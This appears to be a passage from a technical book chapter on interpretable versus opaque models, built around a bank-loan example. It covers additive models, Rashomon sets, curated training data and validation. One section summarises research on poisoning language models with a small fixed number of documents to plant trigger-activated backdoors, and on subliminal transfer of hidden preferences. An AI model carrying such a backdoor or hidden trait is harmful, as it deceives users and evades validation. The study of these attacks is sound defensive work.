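On accuracy, Rudin draws on experience with New York's power grid, where the task was to predict failures from messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), Rudin recalls that an opaque model had suggested repairs that made no sense. The power company's engineers could read the simple models that replaced it, which helped them correct both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above what the opaque models had reached, though the opaque models might also have improved on the corrected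 data.

The case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions rests partly on avoiding practical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, independently of each other, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their form, compared with about 3 per cent if the model used only three facts. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out, which they could see at once in a readable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, whereas even one error may be too many in a high-stakes decision.

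Rudin's proposed rule is less absolute than the paper's title. It would prohibit deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable ones on the same task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, but considers this better than making a flawed decision.

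### How an additive model computes a prediction

A generalised additive model, like the one in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, adds up one curve for each input. For the loan data, with pair terms included, it would be

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁₂) + (pair terms).

Here *p* is the estimated risk of default, and the left side is its log-odds. β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is the curve for one input. A pair term depends on two inputs, so it can capture the extra risk of a low income combined with high debts. The bank can draw each pair term as a coloured map.

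Suppose the model assesses an applicant as follows:

| Part of the model | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.75 |
| Income of 30,000 | +0.35 |
| Debts of 45 per cent of income | +0.50 |
| Two late payments | +0.70 |
| Request for 8,000 | −0.20 |
| The other eight inputs together | −0.15 |
| Income and debts as a pair | +0.10 |
| **Total** | **−1.45** |

The estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.45), or 0.19, so the bank refuses the loan. If the curve for late payments gives +0.35 for one late payment, the same applicant with one fewer would have a total of −1.80 and a risk of 0.14, so the bank would approve the loan.

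An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from thousands of very small decision trees. Training goes through the inputs in turn, and each new tree uses a single input to reduce the error left by the earlier trees. Adding up all the trees that use income gives the income curve. The program then looks for useful pairs of inputs and fits those in a similar way.

The bank's income clause, which was hard to prove for the network, is easy to check for the interpretable model. The checker adds the income-and-debts map to the income curve at each level of debt. If none of the resulting curves ever rises, a higher income never raises the estimate. The curves consist of flat steps, so a simple program can compare them all quickly.

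### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows what people can learn by reading a model. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods they compared.

The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on the networks. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, reports that someone else was using the same data to train a model made of readable rules. That model was less accurate than the network, but it learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

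The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so patients with both were likely to be admitted at once, perhaps to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

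According to Caruana (2017), the team did not consider the neural network safe and used logistic regression on patients instead. The network had learned from the same records as the rules, so it had probably picked up the asthma pattern too. Once the rules had revealed that fault, the team could have tested the network for it, but they had no such clue to other patterns of the same kind.

Scoring the model on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The asthma rule was correct for them and improved the score. A model that treated asthma as dangerous would have been much safer but scored slightly worse.

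Caruana later returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model that includes pair terms. *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* reports that such models are often as accurate as fully complex ones, and that people can recognise the surprising patterns and remove them. A doctor could flatten the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Some of the original effect remains if other inputs, such as a prescription for an inhaler, also indicate asthma.

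The bank could use an additive model in the same way. If the term for the branch code shows a large drop in risk at the branch that used to lend only to doctors, a manager who knows the branch's history can explain the drop and delete it from the model. Spotting a false pattern by reading the model depends on such knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, and a false pattern that agreed with their beliefs would have been much easier to miss. The curves would also look normal if the records had left out refused applicants, because that problem is in the data.

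### Many good models for one dataset

Many different models can fit one dataset about equally well. This fact underlies underspecification, and Rudin's explanation for why interpretable models do well also starts from it. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models *F* as

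*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*) + θ },

where *L̂* is the error on the training data, *f̂* is the best model in the class and θ is a tolerance that the user chooses. If the bank's best model is wrong about 10 per cent of the loans and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong about 11 per cent or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

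The larger the share of good models in a class, the more likely it is that some of them are simple. Suppose 1 per cent of the models in a complex class are good, and 500 models in the class are simple. If those 500 were a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one was good would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. If only one model in a million were good, the chance would be 0.05 per cent.

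Readable models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this version of their argument artificial. They therefore also prove a result that replaces random sampling with two other conditions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple one within distance δ. The second is that the loss is smooth, meaning that the losses of two models differ by at most *K* times the distance between them. A simple model within δ of the best complex one then has a loss at most *K*δ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if *K*δ is no more than θ. A larger Rashomon set must contain more simple models.

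Whether the theorem applies depends mostly on the condition about distance. For the loan data, a sum of curves and a few pair terms plausibly comes close to any good model. For photographs, nothing suggests that short rules about pixels come close to a good neural network, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a good simple model. Some of the 2019 results also rest on an assumption about the models with the lowest true error, which Semenova and colleagues acknowledge nobody can check in practice.

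*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy, indirect test for a large Rashomon set, which is to run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

When the Rashomon set is large, the bank also can't conclude from a single model that an input is needed for accuracy. If its network relies on the branch code, another equally accurate model may not, and the bank can choose that one. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin recommends examining the whole set to find which inputs matter in every good model and which matter only in some.

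### Noise and simpler models

Many outcomes that people most want to predict are partly random. Whether a borrower repays may depend on a job loss or divorce that nobody could have foreseen from the application. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this randomness leads to simpler models in four steps.

Noise in the recorded outcomes makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10 per cent of loans and each recorded outcome is flipped with a probability of 20 per cent, the model's measured error rate rises to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26. An error that occurs at rate *q* has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The variance rises for every model in the class, according to the theorem, as long as the flips are independent and each has a probability below one half. (If noise pushes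 a model's error above one half, the theorem replaces the model with its opposite.) Other versions of the theorem allow some groups of cases to be noisier than others.

**Higher variance allows a larger gap between training and real performance.** With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model among those with nearly the lowest true error satisfies

*L*(*f*) − *L̂*(*f*) ≤ (2 / 3*n*) ln(*r* / δ) + √[(2σ² / *n*) ln(*r* / δ)],

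where *L* is the true error, *n* is the number of training cases, *r* is the number of these models and σ² is the largest variance among them. (Here δ is a probability, not a distance.) Raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 makes the second term nearly half as large again. This is an upper limit, so the theorem does not prove that the gap itself grows.

An analyst who sees a model do much better on training data than on validation data will usually switch to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and used cross-validation to set the depth of a decision tree. The selected trees became shallower as the noise increased.

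**A larger share of the models are good in the simpler class.** The proof shows that this share, called the Rashomon ratio, is higher for decision trees of depth *d* than for trees of depth *d* + 1. It covers trees that branch fully down to a fixed depth and have fewer than 2^(2^*d*) inputs, all yes-or-no. It also assumes that each leaf of every good tree classifies at least θ*n* more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and that at least *d* inputs are so uninformative that no tree built from them alone is good. The ratio also fell with depth on all 14 datasets for which Semenova and colleagues calculated it.

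Semenova and colleagues prove that, in ridge regression (a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights), adding more random noise to the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio. The noise has the same effect as a stronger penalty. This theorem is separate from the four steps, which concern noise in the outcomes.

Rudin told Scallan that, under very general conditions, simple models will perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. The 2023 theorems support a narrower claim. A high ratio means that many models in the simple class come close to the best one in that class, which could still be worse than the best complex model. The analyst still has to rule that out by comparing the models' validation scores on the bank's own data. Semenova and colleagues also write that their link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by theory. In one experiment,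 they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees generally grew with the noise.

The bound also shrinks as *n* grows, so noise alone is a weaker reason to expect a tie on a dataset with hundreds of thousands of cases.

### Comparisons on tabular data

An early comparison concerned criminal risk. A program called CORELS searches for the short list of rules that minimises

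(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, the program took less than a minute to find this list and prove it optimal:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
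- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. That is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that either method is good enough to influence bail decisions. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin found no difference in performance between interpretable and opaque models on FICO's data, and an additive model won a prize.

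*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It covers ten kinds of model, trained on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. Earlier work on such surveys often reported an AUC near 0.89. Two of the 39 inputs were a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may be consequences of the heart attack. The table shows six of the models with and without these two inputs, and with only the 15 inputs that people can report without having seen a doctor.

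| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two leaking inputs | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL (large pretrained network) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

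The choice of inputs affected performance far more than the choice of model. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, after which the best and worst of the ten were only 0.0045 apart. The EBM scored 0.0010 below TabICL, which means TabICL correctly ranked about one more pair of people in a thousand. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a deficit of less than 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM met this standard against all nine other models.

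The models probably tied because the answers contain little information beyond what separate curves and a few pairs can capture. Even logistic regression, which has no curves, came within 0.004 of the best model. Noise probably isn't the main reason, since the models had about 265,000 training cases.

The models in the study were recognising past heart attacks, so the results do not show how well any of them would predict future ones. Some leakage may also remain, because the inputs still included people's ratings of their general health, which a heart attack may have lowered.

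Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to examine a difference in detection rates between the sexes. At a threshold meant to catch at least 85 per cent of cases, it detected 75.4 per cent of the women who had had a heart attack and 89.0 per cent of the men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs accounted for much of the difference. Editing the terms and adjusting the constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point.

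Separate thresholds for women and men reduced the gap about as much without requiring anyone to read the model, and they worked equally well for XGBoost. The EBM did show how sex entered the estimate, through terms that pair it with age, general health and smoking. The repair also widened the difference between women and men in how often a positive result was correct, from 0.038 to 0.070.

Interpretability reduced performance more in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, where the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower, though that model had no pair terms. The bank can find out which result its own loans resemble by training both kinds of model on them, which would take perhaps a day's work.

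### Improving a readable model with an opaque one

An opaque model can also help people build a better interpretable one. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this in a study of falls among 220,341 Scottish patients aged 50 or older. Their interpretable model was a Cox model, a standard medical method that multiplies a baseline rate of falls by a factor for each patient characteristic. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which characteristics to include, which have nonlinear effects, and which interact.

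Yan and Tsaftaris trained an opaque forest of decision trees on the same records and used SHAP to explain it. They used the attributions to recommend three changes to the Cox model: dropping 15 of the 59 candidate inputs, giving age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation curved effects, and letting the effect of age depend on four other inputs, including stroke and osteoporosis.

The revised model's C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719. The 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from 0.001 to 0.007, so the improvement is probably real but very small. With all 409 available inputs, the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 when estimates are neither too extreme nor too cautious, also improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

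An inaccurate explanation does less harm here than when the bank uses one to justify a refusal. If SHAP suggests an interaction that isn't real, adding it to the Cox model will not improve the score on test data, and doctors can see the term and question it.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to EBMs. They fitted TabPFN, another large pretrained network for tables, measured which groups of inputs jointly affected its outputs, and added the most frequent groups to the EBM. They then ranked six models by average error on a collection of small regression datasets. The improved EBM had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN itself at 1.63. Ranks don't show how large the differences were. Some of the added terms can involve three inputs, too many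 to draw as a single curve or map.

### Images, language and weather

Interpretable models do well on tabular data partly because each column already has a meaning. A late payment means much the same in every credit application. The brightness of a pixel has no meaning without the pixels around it, so an additive model with one curve per pixel would be useless for finding pneumonia on an X-ray. No interpretable model can hold a conversation like the bank's chatbot, and the hurricane model that now gives the best track forecasts is also opaque.

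Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that people can still make part of such a model interpretable. One design learns typical parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of bird. To classify a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the photograph are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities, so a person can see which prototypes contributed to the result. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

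*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) applies a comparable design to tables. It changes the last step of TabICL so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing models of this type. For example, a loan officer using such a model could see that an estimated default risk of 0.20 came mostly from 30 past borrowers, six of whom defaulted.

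In both designs, the opaque part still determines which cases count as similar. The officer can look up the 30 borrowers but cannot see why the network treats them as similar. If it grouped them by branch, the officer might notice this in their files, but could miss a less obvious shortcut. These models are easier to check than an ordinary network but much harder to check than a sum of curves.

Rudin's proposed rule would allow the hurricane model, since no interpretable model performs as well. For a mixed task, people can limit what the opaque part is used for. A hospital could use a neural network to measure a tumour on a scan, have a radiologist check the measurement, and use an additive model to combine it with the patient's age and history.

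### Curves too ragged to check

An additive model can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps of EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot meaningfully compare them with what they know. The bank's income curve might fall at 31,000, rise at 31,400 and fall again at 32,000. A reviewer could see every step without knowing which ones reflect real differences between borrowers.

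Koike's remedy, published in November 2026, restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Training chooses the pairs of inputs and the position, height and width of each hill. In an example with three terms, the model estimates whether a passenger on the *Titanic* survived. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the second term. The four numbers add up to about −1.92, which gives a 13 per cent chance of survival, and the passenger died.

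Koike compared a 15-term version with other models on six datasets. The first three rows show the typical size of the error, so lower is better, and the other rows show the AUC.

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM, separate curves | Koike's model | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle hire | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
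| *Titanic* | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes the simpler model's accuracy as comparable to that of standard additive models, which is a little generous. The model did much better than an EBM with separate curves on bicycle hire, where combinations of inputs matter a great deal, but worse on four of the other five datasets. On diabetes, it did no better than a plain weighted sum, which is even easier to read. So the tie between readable and opaque models in the cardiovascular study may partly depend on curves too detailed for anyone to check. The accuracy a bank would lose by smoothing those curves depends on its data, and the bank can measure the loss before choosing.

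### Whether people catch more errors

Even a model with two inputs and visible weights may not help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Only some participants could see its weights, but its predictions were the same for everyone.

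Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

Participants saw a model's price estimate for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the error less than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

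Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

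These results seriously challenge the assumption that a readable model makes each decision safer, but they are less relevant to validation. The participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project judged a rule that would apply to every patient. A validator who sees that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom has time to check how it prices a small apartment with three bathrooms.

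The bank could test its own loan officers in the same way before relying on them to catch errors. It could also have them write down an estimate before they see the model's, and have a program flag applications with unusual combinations of facts.

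## Smaller models trained on curated data

A loan officer who reads every curve of an additive model still cannot see that the bank's records leave out refused applicants. Some researchers therefore want more control over what a model learns from and what people use it for. They would build a smaller model for one task and train it on curated data, which somebody has selected, checked and documented for that purpose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

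1. A model can only have learned what its training data contain, so people who know the data know the limits of the model.
2. A narrow task has fewer kinds of input, so tests can cover more of them.
3. A model with fewer parameters is easier to inspect and to prove things about.
4. A small model trained for a narrow task on curated data is therefore easier to validate than a large one trained on whatever its developers could collect.

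Even if all of this is right, the smaller model still has to do the job well enough.

### Who makes the case

In their 2021 paper on large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget. Otherwise a dataset can become too large to document afterwards.

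Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, apply similar reasoning to military uses such as choosing targets. They regard training data as the specification of an AI system. Engineers of military and safety-critical systems must be able to trace every component through development and manufacture to show that nobody has tampered with it. Nobody can do this for a commercial model trained on web pages from unknown sources, with answers rated by people the buyer cannot identify. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that states assess whether they can build models solely for military use that are not based on commercial ones.

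Their case is stronger on security than on accuracy. They concede that a purpose-built military model would still have the inaccuracies of neural networks, and that an enemy who could observe its outputs might still extract its training data. They leave open whether such models would be more accurate.

In *The Case for Compact AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, the software engineering researcher Tim Menzies uses results to argue for compact AI. Many engineering tasks involve choosing among thousands of possible settings for a program, and measuring the effect of each choice is slow. Menzies's program, BareLogic, measures four random settings and trains a simple classifier to separate the best from the rest. It then measures the untested setting that looks most promising, and repeats. Finally, it returns the best setting found and a small decision tree that a person can read.

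Across 63 tasks, BareLogic closed 62 per cent of the gap between an average setting and the best one with eight measurements, nearly 80 per cent with 16 and about 90 per cent with 32. Using 64 hardly improved on 32. This is good evidence that such tasks do not need a large model, but it does not carry over easily to lending, because the bank has to judge every applicant. BareLogic only has to find one good setting, and even 32 settings drawn at random would on average include one from about the best 3 per cent.

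Tate (2026), in *Small Data, High Quality*, makes the statistician's case for small, high-quality datasets, which applies to test data as well. Tate cites an audit by Northcutt and colleagues that found wrong labels on an average of 3.3 per cent of the cases in ten popular benchmark datasets. A perfect model would be marked wrong on those cases, and a complex model can score higher by reproducing the labelling errors. Tate reports that simpler models did better once reviewers had corrected the labels. If the bank can check only some of its records by hand, the 20,000 test loans are a sensible place to start.

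### Four separate properties

A model can be small, narrow, interpretable or trained on curated data without having the other three properties. The bank's network is small and narrow but not interpretable. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule was narrow and interpretable, but it was trained on hospital records that nobody had curated for the purpose.

A language model can be small in its number of parameters but not in the amount of its training data. *The Big Shrink in LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Microsoft's phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and runs on a phone. Its developers trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone could check by hand.

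*Small-model approach could be more effective*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, uses "small" mainly for the data a model draws on. Its main example is Meditron, a medical language model whose developers added medical texts to Llama, Meta's general-purpose model. The article describes Meditron as relying exclusively on verified medical datasets, but a validator who checks those texts still cannot remove whatever Llama had already learned.

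The article also describes chatbots that look up answers in a limited set of approved documents. The bank, for example, could give its chatbot only the current terms of its accounts. This makes the source of a correct answer easy to check, but the article overstates the benefit when it claims that this prevents the spread of incorrect information. The model is still large, and it can misread the documents or add something from its earlier training.

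A small model can also produce fluent explanations without being interpretable. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a language model with about two billion parameters to imitate a larger system. The smaller model runs on an ordinary laptop, estimates how much a student would benefit from an advanced mathematics course, and explains the estimate in plain sentences.

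In simulations, Pan and colleagues first trained the small model on the true effects, and it reproduced them with a correlation above 0.90. When they trained it on the output of a realistic statistical model instead, it repeated that model's errors in equally confident prose. On real data, 98.8 per cent of its explanations passed an automatic audit. But the audit compares each explanation with the statistical model's output, so an explanation can pass even if the estimate it describes is wrong.

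### What filtering can remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the claim that data limit what a model can know, using language models that are neither small nor narrow. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the whole collection, and others on a version without documents on areas of biology that people could misuse.

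A simple program first searched for words from a list of technical terms. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main collection contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder version had a small classifier review the flagged documents used in the final stage of training and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

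The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the stricter of two tests of the removed knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

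The standard test of a model's knowledge offers four answers to each question. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. To measure what a model does not know, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

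The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing information when given a passage that contained the answer. A claim that a model lacks some knowledge therefore does not cover the same model connected to a search engine. Adding a safeguard that disrupted the model's use of such passages helped, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood both further training and supplied information.

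This ability also lets the bank's chatbot answer from approved documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model could give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

Filtering worked here because it targeted factual knowledge that appears in recognisable documents. Choosing the training data gives much less control over the rule a model learns from it. The bank knows every number in its 180,000 training records, but its network may still have learned to favour one branch. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs, and the classifiers behaved differently on unfamiliar ones.

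### Bad documents and hidden traits

Even if the documents a filter misses are a tiny share of a large dataset, they can matter if somebody planted them deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. They designed these documents to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

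The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor was nearly the same for every size of model. The largest dataset, at 260 billion tokens, was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned documents needed was about 43 times smaller. A curator who reports that 99.99 per cent of a dataset is clean has therefore not ruled out a backdoor. Held-out scores would not reveal a backdoor either, unless the test cases contained the trigger.

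People can read an entire dataset only if it is very small. Six billion tokens is about 4.5 billion English words, which would take one person about 150 working years to read at 250 words a minute. For a language model, "curated" therefore nearly always means that another program did most of the checking, and that program's errors affect the evidence. Curation works better for the bank's loan records, because a clerk can check a random sample against the original paperwork.

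Sometimes even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers it produced, and the second model sometimes acquired the same preference, although the data never mentioned animals.

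Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA adapts a model efficiently by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A setting called the rank controls the number of additional weights. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a rank of 16 means training 65,536 new weights instead of about 4.2 million.

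In the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues studied most closely, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened or vanished at much higher or lower ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the original weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, with its usual system prompt, on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves. When asked about its favourite animal with the same prompt, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent. Without a system prompt, the trained model mentioned them in only 12.9 per cent.

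These results show that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it still matters for validation because many organisations use LoRA to adapt models. A validator who tested the model without its usual system prompt could also easily have missed the preference, so tests should use the exact system prompt that the model will have when it serves customers.

Curators should also record which model generated any synthetic training data and the instructions it was given, because the text alone may not show what a model trained on it will learn.

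### What a narrow task does for testing

Suppose the bank reduces its application form to ten facts and records each as low, medium or high. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible applications. Even if the model is opaque, a computer can list its decision on every application in moments. Checking the income clause against the complete list proves whether the clause holds, without any special tool.

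This makes the model less accurate, because it treats everyone in an income band alike. The bank also still needs evidence about who repays, since the list shows only what the model decides. Narrowing the chatbot's stated task helps much less, because customers can type anything even if the bank says the chatbot only answers questions about cards.

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests FlowXAI, a system that combines a narrow task, curated data and readable rules. FlowXAI helps doctors tell several cancers of the blood and lymph nodes apart. A laboratory instrument measures proteins on tens of thousands of cells from each patient's blood. FlowXAI sorts the cells with rules, such as whether the level of a certain protein is above a threshold, and several sets of rules then vote on the diagnosis.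 FlowXAI labels its answer confident, probable or challenging, depending on how far the sets of rules agree.

A separate program curates the training data by looking for unusual samples. It plots every pair of proteins against each other, divides each plot into nine tiles and calculates the share of cells in each tile. Eleven proteins give 55 pairs and 495 tiles. Samples whose tiles differ too much from the typical pattern stay out of training but remain in the test data. Specialists examined 100 of the excluded samples and found that 96 had problems that would have hampered a reliable diagnosis.

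In one experiment, Thrun and colleagues trained FlowXAI on 512 blood samples, half from healthy people and half from patients, out of a full dataset of 19,493. They compared its Matthews correlation coefficient with that of an earlier neural network trained on 18,274 samples. The coefficient is 100 per cent for perfect classification and about zero for guessing.

| FlowXAI's own label | Share of test samples | Matthews correlation |
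|---|---|---|
| Confident | 49% | 87% |
| Probable | 30% | 62% |
| Challenging | 21% | 23% |

The neural network scored 83 per cent. Thrun and colleagues point out that FlowXAI did better on its confident cases, but the comparison is uneven because the network had to classify every case, including the difficult ones. Across all the test samples, FlowXAI trained on 512 samples probably did worse than the network. The abstract mentions a saving in data of about two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but 18,274 is only about 36 times 512.

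Another experiment in the same study supports readable rules more strongly. Trained on 15,594 samples, FlowXAI scored 81.8 per cent on all the test samples, close to the network's 83 per cent. The two figures come from different test sets, and the network's is based on a single split of the data, so the gap may not reflect a real difference. The rules therefore seem to be nearly as accurate as the network, but this version needed nearly as much training data. Removing unusual samples from the larger training set improved the results only modestly.

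Some of the errors had little to do with the amount of data. Hairy cell leukaemia had the fewest samples in the main comparison, 202, yet FlowXAI separated it better than some diseases with more. The differences between diseases remained when each had 32 training samples. Thrun and colleagues attribute them mainly to the diseases overlapping in the proteins measured, so measuring other proteins may help more than collecting more samples of the same kind.

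### Choosing the training cases

Curation can also mean choosing which correct records a model should learn from. Ghose and Ravindran proposed a way to automate this in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019). A program draws a sample of the training data, trains a small model on it and measures the model's accuracy on other cases. It then adjusts how it draws the sample and repeats these steps. Eight numbers control the sampling, regardless of how many inputs the data have.

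The best training sample for a small model may look quite different from the cases it will be used on, as *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) also found with a related method. One plausible reason is that a decision tree with five leaves has only a few splits. If most of the bank's loans are easy to judge, the tree may use its splits on them. A sample with more borderline loans can shift the splits to those instead. Both studies found that the improvement occurs mostly in small models, which fits this explanation.

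In *Data Selection*, Ghose (2022) tested whether selecting training data could make old, simple models competitive with newer specialised ones. In one of three tests, a decision tree had to reproduce a division of the data into two to ten groups, with exactly one leaf for each group. A standard tree method from 1984 did much worse than two recent methods designed for the task, but after data selection its average rank was between theirs. Ghose had picked datasets on which the old method was known to do badly, so the typical improvement may be smaller. The other two tests, on different kinds of model, also showed significant improvements.

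If the bank used this method, it would have to correct the model's probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers default, but the selected sample contains equal numbers of defaulters and people who repaid. An applicant whose true risk is 0.10 would get an estimate of about 0.50, and the bank would refuse nearly everyone if it kept its limit of 0.15. The bank would also need a test set that the program had never used, because the program may try many samples (2,000 in the experiment with groups) before choosing one.

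### Language models with readable parts

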